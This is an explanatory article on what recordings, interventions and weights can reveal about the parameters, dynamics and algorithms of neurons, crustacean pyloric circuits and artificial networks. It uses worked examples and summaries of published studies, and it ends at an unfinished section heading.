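# Identifiability of neural mechanisms: what activity and behaviour reveal about the inside of brains and artificial networks

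## What it means for internal parameters to be identifiable

Researchers who study brains or artificial neural networks can often see what a system does but not how its parts are set. A physiologist may record a nerve cell's voltage for hours and still not know how many ion channels of each type are in its membrane. Identifiability concerns whether such a recording could ever determine these numbers. A model's parameters are identifiable from a given kind of observation when only one setting of them could have produced it. When several settings fit equally well, an explanation based on one of them may describe a mechanism the real system does not have, however closely it matches the data.

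### The forward map and the inverse problem

A model of a neuron uses a list of numbers, its parameters, to predict observations. For example, it might predict a voltage trace from the strengths of the cell's ion channels and synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal to each other). If we write θ for the parameters and f(θ) for the predictions, the function f is called the forward map, and computing it is usually routine. The inverse problem is to infer the θ that produced a given set of observations.

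Oujbara, Ambrosio and Aziz-Alaoui (2026), in *Physics-constrained inference of somatic dynamics from dendritic recordings with sparse somatic supervision*, used simulated voltage from a neuron's dendrite, the branch that receives input, to try to reconstruct the voltage at the cell body and some of the conductances there. With the dendritic trace alone, their method produced a smooth curve with no spikes, off by 10 to 14 mV. Adding direct readings of the cell body at 5 per cent of the time points cut the error to about 2 mV and brought the estimates of the two main conductances to within 0.1 per cent of their true values.

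Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, define identifiability as a one-to-one forward map: different parameters must give different distributions of data. Without noise, the condition is

f(θ₁) = f(θ₂) implies θ₁ = θ₂.

A fitting method can fail even when this condition holds. A better method than that of Oujbara and colleagues might recover more from the same dendritic trace. Proving non-identifiability requires two different parameter settings that give identical observations. One such pair is enough, as Panachakel (2026) points out in *A Mathematical Framework for EEG Functional Connectivity* for statistics computed from scalp recordings.

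### Two conductances and one resting voltage

The smallest useful example has two parameters. It is a cell whose membrane holds potassium channels and sodium channels. Each type has a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it, and a reversal potential, the voltage at which its current stops. The current through each type is its conductance times the difference between the membrane voltage V and the reversal potential. At rest the two currents sum to zero, as in Stony Brook University's textbook treatment of this circuit, *Membrane Potential*.

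Let the potassium conductance p be 3 nS (nanosiemens), with a reversal potential of −90 mV, and the sodium conductance s be 1 nS, with a reversal potential of +50 mV. Setting the total current to zero gives

V = (−90p + 50s) / (p + s) = (−270 + 50) / 4 = −55 mV.

Now double both conductances, to 6 and 2 nS. The top and bottom of the fraction double together, and V stays at −55 mV. An experimenter could record both cells at rest for a year through a perfect amplifier and have nothing to tell them apart by. The recording is still worth something, because rearranging the formula gives

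p / s = (50 − V) / (V + 90) = 105 / 35 = 3.

The resting voltage fixes the ratio of the conductances exactly while leaving each conductance open.

Injecting a current distinguishes the two cells, because it raises the voltage by the current divided by the total conductance. A current of 20 pA (picoamperes) raises the first cell's voltage by 5 mV, to −50 mV, and the second's by 2.5 mV, to −52.5 mV. Dividing 20 pA by 5 mV gives a total conductance of 4 nS for the first cell, and since the ratio is 3, the only solution is p = 3 and s = 1. Identifiability is always relative to a model, and this one assumes that the conductances stay constant as the voltage changes, which is not true of real sodium channels.

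Physiologists face the same difficulty when measuring the excitatory and inhibitory inputs to a neuron. Müller-Komorowska, Parabucki and colleagues (2021), in *A novel theoretical framework for simultaneous measurement of excitatory and inhibitory conductances*, note that a conductance can change without changing the voltage if its reversal potential lies near rest. Their remedy is also to inject current, as two fast sine waves. The size of the voltage response gives the total conductance from moment to moment, and the total and the voltage together give the excitatory and inhibitory conductances. They have demonstrated the method in simulated cells.

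The best-known model of the nerve impulse has an ambiguity of the same kind. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who published it in 1952, wrote each current as a maximal conductance g multiplied by gating variables, each the probability that a gate is open. They worked with voltage clamp, a feedback circuit that holds the voltage constant and records the current needed to do so. Walch and Eisenberg (2015), in *Parameter identifiability and identifiable combinations in generalized Hodgkin-Huxley models*, asked what perfect clamp data could determine. With one gate m, the model is

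I = g m (V − E) and dm/dt = (m∞ − m) / τ,

where E is the reversal potential, m∞ the value at which the gate settles and τ its time constant. Solving the first equation for m and substituting into the second removes the hidden variable:

τ dI/dt + I = g m∞ (V − E).

Because the experimenter knows V and E, the current trace determines τ and the product g m∞, but not g and m∞ separately. Doubling g while halving both m∞ and the gate's starting value leaves the trace unchanged. Walch and Eisenberg call the product an identifiable combination. If the experimenter also knows the gate's starting value, the initial current determines g, and therefore m∞. Even without that value, g must be at least as large as the product, because m∞ is a probability and cannot exceed one.

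### Structural and practical non-identifiability

No amount of resting data can distinguish the two cells, because they give exactly the same observations at rest. This is structural non-identifiability. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) defines a parameter as structurally identifiable if any two parameter settings with the same output must agree on its value. Where this condition fails, there is usually a whole curve or surface of settings that fit equally well. In the example, it is the line p = 3s, and if a fitting routine returns one point on that line, the point is arbitrary.

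Some structural failures are milder. Preston and colleagues give the example of the model exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t), where swapping the two rates leaves the output unchanged. The data determine the two rates but not which is θ₁ and which is θ₂, so the model is identifiable locally (among nearby settings) but not globally. Reordering the internal units of an artificial network likewise leaves its output unchanged.

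Practical non-identifiability comes from a shortage of information in the data. Suppose the experimenter injects 2 pA instead of 20, and each voltage reading carries a random error with a standard deviation of 1 mV. The first cell's voltage should shift by 0.5 mV. If one reading at rest and one under current show that shift, its 95 per cent confidence interval still runs from below zero to about 3.3 mV. The total conductance is the current divided by the shift, so its interval starts at about 0.6 nS and has no upper limit, because a very large conductance would produce a shift too small to detect. Averaging 400 readings at each current level narrows the interval to between 3.1 and 5.5 nS.

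Wieland and colleagues call a model and dataset practically identifiable when every parameter has a finite confidence interval, and they call a failure practical when more measurements of the same quantities would fix it. More resting data would never fix the first example, so its failure is not a practical one. In a real project it can be hard to tell whether more measurements would help, and wrongly assuming that they would can waste months of recording.

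### Stiff and sloppy directions

Identifiability is a matter of degree, ranging from a conductance known to within 1 per cent to one with no upper limit. The Fisher information matrix measures this degree using sensitivities, which are how much each prediction changes when each parameter changes a little. If J holds these sensitivities, with a row for each data point and a column for each parameter, and the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the matrix is JᵀJ/σ². Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in parameter space, which is a way of changing the parameters together. The matching eigenvalue is the amount of information the data carry about that direction, and the uncertainty along it is roughly one over the eigenvalue's square root. If an eigenvalue is zero, a small step in that direction changes none of the predictions.

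For the two-conductance cell, it helps to measure changes in p and s as percentages, which amounts to taking their logarithms. At rest, a 1 per cent increase in p lowers the voltage by about 0.26 mV, and a 1 per cent increase in s raises it by the same amount. The matrix therefore has one positive eigenvalue, for changes in the ratio of p to s, and one eigenvalue of exactly zero, for scaling both conductances together. Adding a reading at 20 pA raises the zero eigenvalue to a small positive number, about 490 times smaller than the other eigenvalue. With 1 mV of noise on each reading, the experimenter can then estimate the ratio to within about 4 per cent, but the total conductance only to within about 28 per cent.

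Modellers call the well-determined directions stiff and the poorly determined ones sloppy. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) argued that sloppiness is normal in models of the chemistry inside cells, and that fitting all the data together could give well-constrained predictions while leaving individual parameters very poorly constrained. The eigenvalues of such models span many orders of magnitude. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) reported eigenvalues that differ by a factor of more than a million, which means that the region of acceptable parameters is over a thousand times as long as it is wide.

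Parameters can be hard to identify because a change in one can compensate for a change in another. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a sum of decaying exponentials. The experimenter observes only the sum, so one decay rate can fall if others rise to make up for it. Models of a small crustacean circuit show the same trade-off on a larger scale, with very different channel and synapse strengths producing nearly the same rhythm. Transtrum and colleagues also explain that sloppy models can still predict well, as long as the predictions depend on the same stiff (tightly constrained) combinations of parameters as the data did.

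That condition is easy to break. A modeller who chose the 6-and-2 cell would predict the true cell's resting voltage perfectly but get its response to injected current wrong by half. Preston and colleagues warn more generally that parameters which hardly matter for the data used in fitting can become critical when someone uses the model elsewhere.

A sloppy model can still be identifiable. Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, examined six sloppy models and found all of them at least locally structurally identifiable. As a rule of thumb, they call a model sloppy when the smallest eigenvalue is less than about a thousandth of the largest. Sloppiness depends on the experiment as well as the model. By their rule, the same two-conductance cell is not quite sloppy under 20 pA, with a ratio of about 1 to 490, but plainly sloppy under 2 pA, with a ratio of about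 1 to 45,000. Either experiment would still give both conductances after enough readings.

Transtrum and colleagues point out that the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix depend on the units of the parameters, so switching a rate from hertz to kilohertz changes them without changing any prediction. Wieland and colleagues object that the matrix describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the best fit. In one of their examples, it gave a finite confidence interval to a parameter whose true interval was infinite. They prefer the profile likelihood, which fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and tracks how fast the fit gets worse. A completely flat profile points to structural non-identifiability, while a profile that rises on one side and levels off on the other, as the total conductance does under 2 pA, points to practical non-identifiability.

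This dispute extends to terminology. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) proposes calling parameters practically identifiable if and only if the Fisher matrix is invertible, meaning it has no zero eigenvalue. Preston and colleagues use the same condition to test local structural identifiability, and reserve "practical" for parameters whose uncertainty is acceptably small. Their usage matches the distinction between what can be separated in principle and what can be separated with the available data.

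### Parameters, dynamics and algorithm

Researchers often want to know something other than the parameters themselves. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, gives a definition that covers any question about how a system works. The data identify the answer if it is the same under every mechanism compatible with the observations and the stated assumptions, even if they leave the mechanism open. For the resting cell, the compatible settings form the line p = 3s, so the data identify the ratio but not the sodium conductance, which could be anything above zero. Panachakel uses the same construction and notes that, as a consequence, a further measurement can shrink the set of possible answers but never enlarge it.

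Most questions about neural systems concern one of three things. One is the system's parameters, which are settings such as channel conductances, synaptic strengths or the weights of an artificial network.

A system's dynamics are the rules by which its state changes over time, from any starting point. Suppose the 3-and-1 cell has a capacitance (a capacity to store charge) of 40 pF and the 6-and-2 cell has one of 80 pF. If either cell's voltage is pushed away from −55 mV and released, it returns with a time constant equal to capacitance divided by total conductance, which is 10 ms for both. Without injected current, the two cells have identical voltage dynamics, although every parameter differs by a factor of two. A recording of the return to rest would therefore determine the dynamics but not the parameters.

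The algorithm specifies which intermediate quantities the system computes and how it combines them. Suppose an animal hears clicks on its left and right and turns to the side with more of them. It could keep a running difference, or keep two counts and compare them at the end. If it never miscounts, its choices are the same either way.

Success with one target does not guarantee success with another. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) trained models on the current and voltage of a simulated Hodgkin–Huxley neuron without its gating variables, then compared the models with the true values of those variables. With three internal variables, the models' prediction error was almost the same from every random starting point, and a simple readout recovered the gates with an R² of 0.995, where 1 is perfect. On unfamiliar stimulation protocols, the readout's R² fell to 0.38,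 though models with six internal variables reached 0.84.

In their more informative result, a readout recovered the fast sodium gate's value under voltage clamp with an R² above 0.99, but the rate of change implied by the model still agreed poorly with the true equations. This is partly because computing the rate of change divides any error in the gate's value by the gate's time constant. That constant is small for a fast gate, so a small error in the value can become a large error in the rate of change.

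The stated model can also be wrong. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference*, tested a model of epileptic seizures whose quantities they could recover from its own simulated data. The model failed to reproduce the core statistics of real recordings from the region where patients' seizures began, so they declined to interpret the recovered quantities as facts about any patient. That seems right, because being able to identify quantities within a model is no evidence that the model is correct.

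### Four kinds of access

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable settings. In the simplest kind, units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum to produce its activation. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Training adjusts the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards, while the activations change with every input. The weights are therefore parameters, and the activations correspond to recorded neural activity.

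Researchers learn about brains and artificial networks through four kinds of access.

| Access | In a brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Stimuli and the animal's responses | Inputs and outputs |
| Activations | Recorded activity, usually from a sample of cells | The value of every hidden unit, on any input |
| Interventions | Injected current, stimulation with light, lesions | Overwriting activations or weights |
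| Weights | A connectome: which neurons connect to which, usually with synapse counts | Every weight, exactly |

In the single-cell example, recording the resting voltage did not separate the conductances, but intervening by injecting current did. Interventions also help in larger simulated systems. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) extends mathematical guarantees of identifiability to nonlinear hidden dynamics under stimulation. In its toy simulations, more, and more varied, stimulation substantially improved the recovery of the hidden states.

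Recordings that omit a system's inputs can be very misleading. In the simulated zebrafish circuit of *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), standard error measures could not pick out the true circuit model once the researchers had removed its sensory input. A crude baseline kept its error low by predicting that activity would stay the same. The paper calls this practical non-identifiability, but more data of the same kind would not obviously fix it, because a variable was missing.

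Reading the weights changes the problem most. Anyone who has an artificial network's weights and wiring knows its parameters exactly and can run it to see how its activations unfold on any input. This does not reveal the algorithm, because more than one account of the procedure may fit the same complete set of weights. In a brain, even the parameters usually have to be inferred. For both kinds of system, the question is which of the three targets each kind of access determines, and which ambiguities would remain with unlimited access of that kind.

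## Different ion-channel and synapse strengths that give the same activity

Most neurons have many more than two types of ion channel, and most of these channels open and close as the voltage changes. Modellers usually describe such a cell with a conductance-based model, which extends Hodgkin and Huxley's equations to as many currents as the cell has. The membrane voltage V follows

C dV/dt = −Σ gᵢ mᵢ^p hᵢ^q (V − Eᵢ) + I,

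where C is the capacitance, I is any injected current, and the sum runs over the channel types. As in the Hodgkin–Huxley model, each type has a maximal conductance g, a reversal potential E and a gate m that opens the channel. Many types also have a second gate, h, that closes it again, and the powers p and q are whole numbers that depend on the channel type. The value at which each gate settles, and how fast it gets there, depend on the voltage. Modellers typically take the gating curves, reversal potentials and capacitance from experiments and treat the maximal conductances as the unknowns. In this section, "mechanism" means these conductances and the strengths of the synapses.

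One channel can replace another because only the total current affects the voltage. Suppose two potassium channels have the same reversal potential, and the second is always open half as much as the first. Removing 10 units of the first and adding 20 units of the second leaves the voltage unchanged at every moment, so this is a case of structural non-identifiability. Real channels overlap only partly. The A-type potassium current fades during a long depolarization (a rise in voltage), while the delayed-rectifier potassium current persists, so one can compensate for the other only during some voltage patterns. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* (Onasch and Gjorgjieva, 2020) attributes degeneracy in neural circuits to this kind of overlap.

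*Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) includes two model cells with similar burst periods but different conductances. The first has four times the sodium conductance of the second (400 versus 100 mS/cm²) and twice the calcium-dependent potassium conductance (10 versus 5 mS/cm²). Their other conductances are equal. In isolation, the first cell produces a burst of spikes every 1.46 seconds and the second every 1.49 seconds. Two cells are not enough to determine whether these conductances hardly affect the period or whether their effects cancel.

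### Twenty million versions of one circuit

The two cells are models of the pacemaker in the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that controls movements of a crustacean's stomach. The ganglion generates the pyloric rhythm, in which the PD (pyloric dilator), LP (lateral pyloric) and PY (pyloric) neurons burst in that order. The synapses between them are inhibitory. The two PD neurons and one AB (anterior burster) neuron form the pacemaker, which bursts without input. Each of its bursts silences the LP and PY neurons, which then fire as they rebound from the inhibition, LP first.

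Prinz and colleagues wanted to know how precisely an animal must set its conductances and synapses to produce this rhythm. They reduced the circuit to three model cells, one for the pacemaker, one for LP and one for all the PY neurons, each with eight membrane conductances. Seven synapses connect the cells. Each synapse carries a current

I = g s (V − E),

where g is the synapse's strength, V is the voltage of the receiving cell, E is the synapse's reversal potential, and s is an activation between 0 and 1 that follows the voltage of the sending cell.

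Each simulated circuit combined one of five pacemakers, one of five LP cells and one of six PY cells, which gave 150 combinations. These cells were chosen from a database of almost 1.7 million single-cell models because they behaved like the real neurons do in isolation. Each synapse could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nS, and the three synapses onto PY could also be set to 1 nS. At 0 nS the synapse is absent, and at 100 nS it is strong enough to hold the receiving cell near the reversal potential. With four synapses at five strengths and three at six, there were 5⁴ × 6³ × 150 = 20,250,000 circuits. Simulating and classifying them all took several months on a computer cluster.

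A circuit counted as "pyloric-like" if the pacemaker's burst ended before LP's began, and LP's burst started before PY's started and ended before PY's ended. To count as "pyloric", it also had to fall within two standard deviations of the mean from 99 lobsters on each of 15 features, including the period, burst lengths and delays between bursts. For the period, that range was 0.95 to 2.07 seconds.

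| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order (pyloric-like) | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features within the lobsters' range (pyloric) | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The circuits that passed the stricter test had little else in common. Every one of the 150 combinations of cells could produce a pyloric rhythm with suitable synapses. Six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength tested, from absent to 100 nS. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nS in only 0.1 per cent of pyloric circuits and never stronger than 30 nS. Physiologists had already found this synapse to be weak in the real circuit.

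Prinz and colleagues also tested whether a tighter requirement than the loose period range of 0.95 to 2.07 seconds would single out one kind of circuit. They picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and, for each, kept only the circuits that came within 10 per cent of it on all 15 features. This left 534, 633 and 207 circuits respectively, and most of the synapses still varied over their full range. The three groups used different pacemaker models, however, because the pacemaker's own period largely sets the circuit's period.

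These circuits produce similar but not identical traces, so the result does not prove structural non-identifiability. If the model described a lobster's circuit exactly, a noiseless recording might still be enough to identify that circuit. But the model leaves out two cell types and treats each neuron as a single compartment, so its errors are probably larger than the differences between the traces.

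The simulations also cannot establish that channel and synapse strengths actually vary in this way among lobsters. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether a database of models can settle how much real circuits vary, and concluded that the question was still open. Answering it requires measurements from animals.

### How much real animals vary

Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, measured three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron in 22 crab preparations. The largest value was 2.9 to 4.0 times the smallest, depending on the conductance, although neurons of this type have a stereotyped firing pattern. Peak potassium current varied by a similar amount, about fourfold, in recordings from a fruit-fly motor neuron cited in *Modeling the Influence of Ion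 Channels on Neuron Dynamics in Drosophila*.

The best evidence that this spread is not just measurement error comes from the two PD neurons that every crab has. The evidence concerns the channel that carries the H current, an inward current that switches on when the voltage falls. The review *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* reports that the amount of messenger RNA for this channel varied three- to fourfold between crabs but closely matched in the two PD neurons of the same crab. If measurement error caused the spread, two neurons from one crab would differ about as much as neurons from different crabs.

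Messenger RNA is only a proxy for conductance, since a cell can make the mRNA for a channel without putting working channels in its membrane. But researchers can measure mRNA for several channel types in one cell. In *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, Tobin, Cruz-Bermúdez and colleagues (2009) measured it for eight types in the large neurons of the crab's cardiac ganglion. They found that mRNA levels varied three- to ninefold, and that the levels for many pairs of channels were correlated.

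These measurements make it hard to argue that each neuron has a single fixed set of parameters. They do not confirm the full range found in the simulations, where most synapses could be anywhere from absent to very strong, and they cover only a few of any one cell's parameters.

### Why an average model can fail

Because physiologists can usually measure only some of a cell's conductances, modellers often combine averages from different animals. Golowasch and colleagues tested this practice on simulated neurons whose conductances were all known. They built 2,000 model cells by drawing five maximal conductances at random, and found 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst. They treated these as recordings of one cell type from 164 animals and averaged each conductance. A new model cell with these average conductances fired three spikes per burst.

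To fire a second spike within a burst, a cell needs enough delayed-rectifier conductance to bring the voltage back down after the first spike and enough sodium conductance to produce the second. A one-spike cell therefore has low sodium conductance, low delayed-rectifier conductance, or both. On a plot of one conductance against the other, these cells fill an L-shaped region, and their average falls outside it, between the arms.

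For example, three of their one-spike cells had sodium and delayed-rectifier conductances of 400 and 20, 50 and 20, and 50 and 100 mS/cm², with all other conductances the same. The midpoint of the first and third cells is 225 and 60, neither of which is low. Another cell in the sample had almost these values, 229 and 60, with somewhat different amounts of the other channels, and it fired more than one spike per burst.

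Adding error bars to the average did not help much. Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 more cells from within one standard deviation of the mean, taking the measured correlations into account, and only 28 per cent were one-spike bursters. Histograms of the individual conductances did not reveal the problem either, because each had a single peak. The L shape appeared only when both conductances were plotted together for each cell.

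Averaging sometimes works. In the same simulations, the average of the cells that fired two spikes also fired two spikes, and the same held for every larger number of spikes. The method works when the mean lies inside the region of conductance values that produce the activity, and checking this requires measuring several conductances in the same cell.

### Differences that appear under perturbation

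Two circuits that produce the same rhythm in different ways may respond differently when conditions change. Onasch and Gjorgjieva recount an example from living animals. Pyloric circuits from different animals normally produce the same stereotyped rhythm, but extreme temperatures make them "crash" in different ways.

Potassium outside the cell, which builds up during intense activity and seizures, has a similar effect in simulations. In *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* (2026), Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues compared three model neurons with different sodium, potassium and chloride conductances. At a potassium concentration of 4.5 mM, the first two cells responded alike to an injected current and the third responded differently. At 12.5 mM, the second and third cells shared a bursting pattern and the first had another. Grouping the cells by their behaviour at the lower concentration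 would therefore give the wrong groups for the higher one.

Cafaro and colleagues then simulated 500 combinations of the three conductances at each of 20 potassium concentrations. At any one concentration, the combinations that produced the same pattern formed a compact region. As the concentration rose, cells from the same region could switch to different patterns, or to the same pattern at different concentrations. Increasing the chloride conductance delayed switches the most, though this ranking depends partly on the model's assumption that chloride concentrations stay constant.

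In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) generated 100 pyloric models with similar rhythms but widely different values for 34 conductances, 27 in the membranes and 7 at the synapses. They then changed either all the membrane conductances or all the synaptic ones by random amounts, up to removing or doubling each one, and counted how often the rhythm persisted. Some models tolerated much larger changes than others despite their similar rhythms, but all 100 tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their membranes. Fournier and colleagues warn that circuits dominated by excitation might behave differently, because the effect of an inhibitory synapse levels off as it gets stronger.

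A circuit's response to perturbation can also help to reveal its parameters. Onasch and Gjorgjieva simulated 7,690 pairs of neurons that inhibit each other and fire alternately, half a cycle apart to within 3 per cent of the cycle. They strengthened and weakened one type of channel at a time, in 15 steps in each direction, and measured how far the timing shifted. For a given perturbation, they could predict whether a circuit would be stable from a particular combination of conductances, even without knowing the rest. The response therefore provides information about that combination that isn't available from the normal rhythm.

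In each of these cases, measuring the response to the perturbation can shrink the compatible set. Similarly, Prinz and colleagues noted that the circuit in the animal must also work under the influence of many neuromodulators (chemicals that change the properties of neurons and synapses), and that requiring this of their models could narrow the ranges they had found.

### Inferring the whole set of compatible parameters

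If one best fit is arbitrary and an average can fail, a modeller needs to find all the parameter combinations that fit the data. A grid search becomes impossible as the number of parameters grows. The three-cell pyloric model has 31 conductances when each can vary freely, and testing every combination of only five values for each would take about 5 × 10²¹ simulations.

Simulation-based inference avoids the grid. It starts from Bayes' rule,

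p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) p(θ),

where θ stands for the parameters and x for the data. The prior p(θ) describes which values are plausible before seeing the data, and the posterior p(θ | x) describes which remain plausible afterwards. The difficulty is the likelihood p(x | θ), which is usually impossible to calculate for a noisy simulation of a neuron. Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, do without it. They draw many parameter settings from the prior, simulate each one, and train an artificial network on the resulting pairs. Given simulated data, the network learns to output a probability distribution over the parameters that could have produced them. They then give it a real recording.

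They first tested the method on a simple model of a visual neuron whose likelihood can be calculated, and their posterior matched the one from a standard sampling method. They then simulated a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron with eight known parameters. The true values lay in a region of high probability, and the posterior narrowed as they supplied more features of the voltage trace. When given only the spike count, the method found settings that produced the right number of spikes at the wrong times. A standard genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and modifies the best-fitting settings, found equally good fits, but only in small parts of the set of compatible settings.

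Gonçalves and colleagues used the method to infer all 31 conductances from 18 features of a crab's recorded pyloric rhythm. Many conductances could vary across most of the prior's range. Two very different settings from the posterior reproduced the rhythm, as did every setting along a continuous path between them, which followed a sloppy direction. Small steps off the path in the most sensitive, or stiff, direction quickly destroyed the rhythm. The recording contained no direct measurement of that crab's conductances, so the test could show that the inferred settings work in the model, but not that the animal's own setting was among them.

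Others have since extended the approach. *Combined statistical-biophysical modeling links ion channel genes to physiology* describes a network trained on 7 million simulations of cortical neurons. The network infers 13 parameters from 23 features of any new recording without further simulation. Gao, Deistler and colleagues (2025), in *Deep inverse modeling reveals dynamic-dependent invariances in neural circuit mechanisms*, moved from single cells and small circuits to larger networks of spiking neurons. For recordings from human brain organoids (small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells) and from mouse hippocampus and cortex, they found hundreds of parameter settings that reproduced the activity. The shape of the set of compatible settings differed between types of activity, so the trade-offs found for one rhythm may not hold for another.

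These methods need features of the activity chosen in advance and often a full voltage trace, but most recordings made outside the cell give only spike times. In *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times*, Brandoit, Ernst and colleagues (2026) use spike times alone. As an intermediate step, they summarise all of a cell's conductances by three numbers, the strengths of its fast, slow and ultra-slow feedback. Each number measures how far the channels acting on that timescale amplify or oppose a small change in voltage near the firing threshold. Fast feedback drives the rise of a spike, slow feedback shapes the recovery from it, and ultra-slow feedback shapes the bursts. Their model of a stomatogastric neuron fires bursts when slow feedback amplifies the voltage change and single spikes when slow feedback opposes it.

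An artificial network, trained on 1.2 million simulated neurons, infers a distribution over slow and ultra-slow feedback values from a cell's spike times. The network does not estimate fast feedback, because it varies little among cells that fire spontaneously. A second algorithm takes a pair of values from this distribution, draws some of the conductances at random, and solves for the others so that the cell has the required feedback. Repeating the random draw gives, within milliseconds, a population of different cells with similar activity.

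To test the procedure, Brandoit and colleagues simulated 256 neurons at each of four pairs of feedback values, gave the procedure only their spike times, and simulated the neurons it produced. The new neurons closely matched the originals in firing rate and, if they burst, in the length and frequency of their bursts. The inferred feedback values clustered around the true ones for bursting cells but spread out along a curve for cells firing single spikes, because slow and ultra-slow feedback have overlapping effects in those cells. The procedure also worked on a model of a dopamine neuron after some retraining.

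For bursting cells, then, spike times determine part of the dynamics fairly well, but not the individual conductances. The range of conductances in the reconstructed population also depends on the distribution used for the random draw, so it does not come from the data alone. The method cannot be used on neurons that are silent at rest, and it misses voltage changes too small to cause a spike. Brandoit and colleagues have not yet compared their populations with conductances measured in real neurons, which they say a complete validation would require.

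### What the compatible circuits have in common

Even when many combinations of ion-channel and synapse strengths fit the same recordings, the recordings can still settle a question about the circuit if the answer is the same for all of those combinations. Several questions about the pyloric circuit come close to meeting this standard. In the simulations of Prinz and colleagues, the pacemaker largely sets the period, and the synapse from LP to PY is never at full strength, but most other synapses can have almost any strength.

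Activity can also constrain the relationships between conductances more tightly than it constrains each conductance. When Gonçalves and colleagues drew each conductance independently from its own inferred range, the resulting circuits rarely produced the rhythm. So the rhythm required particular combinations of values, even though almost every pair of conductances was only weakly correlated across the circuits that did produce it.

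Conductances can compensate for one another even when any two of them are only weakly correlated. For example, if 11 conductances vary to the same extent but must always add up to the same total, any two have a correlation of only −0.1, because the other nine can offset most of a change in either. If the other nine are held fixed, the remaining two trade off exactly, with a correlation of −1. Gonçalves and colleagues similarly fixed all but two conductances in the pyloric model at working values, and found that the remaining pair was narrowly constrained and often strongly correlated. The correlations were strongest within a single neuron and often stayed much the same whatever values the other conductances had. This suggests that conductances in this circuit vary widely because they compensate for one another, not because they have no effect.

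Some of these correlations match experiments. In all three model cells, a higher A-type potassium conductance went with a higher H conductance. Gonçalves and colleagues cite experiments in which forcing PD and LP neurons to make more of the A-type channel led to a compensating increase in the H current. *Conductance Ratios and Cellular Identity* describes the positive link between these two currents as the first such link found in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion. The comparison covers the direction of the relationship, not its exact size. A cell might regulate two channels together for reasons unrelated to the rhythm, so a correlation measured in animals does not prove that the rhythm requires it.

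In other neurons, pairs of parameters are less strongly correlated. Mishra and Narayanan (2018), in *Disparate forms of heterogeneities and interactions among them drive channel decorrelation*, generated 20,000 models of a granule cell, a type of neuron in the mammalian hippocampus, by varying 40 parameters at random. Only 126 models matched the real cells on all nine physiological measurements, yet the parameters of those models were only weakly correlated in pairs. As the 11-conductance example shows, weak pairwise correlations can coexist with tight constraints that involve many parameters at once.

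The relationships between channels' messenger RNA levels also differ between cell types. *Modeling the Influence of Ion Channels on Neuron Dynamics in Drosophila* cites measurements from the crustacean stomatogastric system in which messenger RNA levels for the sodium channel and the Shab potassium channel were correlated in gastric mill neurons but independent in every other cell type examined.

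## Inferring connections and dynamics from recorded activity

Most brain circuits have far more neurons than the pyloric circuit. Researchers who record from many neurons at once usually want to know which neurons drive which, and how strongly. In this section, "mechanism" first means the weights of the connections between neurons, and later the dynamics that those weights produce.

The simplest case to analyse is a linear network in which an experimenter records every neuron. Let x be the list of the neurons' activities, each measured from its average, and let W be the matrix of weights, where Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. Suppose that activity changes slowly, so that each neuron's activity equals the weighted sum of its inputs plus some noise ξ of its own. The noise is independent between neurons and has a variance of 1 in each. Then

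x = Wx + ξ, or x = (I − W)⁻¹ξ,

where I is the identity matrix. Unlimited data would give the experimenter the exact covariance matrix S, which holds the variance of each neuron and the degree to which each pair varies together at the same moment. For this network,

S⁻¹ = (I − W)ᵀ(I − W).

The covariances determine the product on the right but not W. Let Q be any orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), so that QᵀQ = I. If we replace I − W with Q(I − W), the product gains a QᵀQ in the middle, which cancels. The network with weights I − Q(I − W) therefore has exactly the same covariances as the original, so W is structurally non-identifiable from the covariances.

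A network of two neurons shows how different the alternatives can be. Suppose neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with a weight of 1 and there are no other connections. The variances are 1 and 2, and the covariance is 1. Rotating by 45 degrees gives a network with the same variances and covariance, but with the connection between the neurons reversed. Neuron 2 now excites neuron 1 with a weight of 0.71, and neuron 1 has no connection to neuron 2. Neurons 1 and 2 also act on themselves, with weights of −0.41 and 0.29 respectively.

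Ruling out self-connections would let an experimenter tell these two networks apart, but it would not help much in larger networks, because with four or more neurons the remaining weights still outnumber the distinct entries of S. If self-connections are possible, a network of 100 neurons has 10,000 weights and S has 5,050 distinct entries, which leaves 4,950 free parameters.

### Using time lags to find the direction

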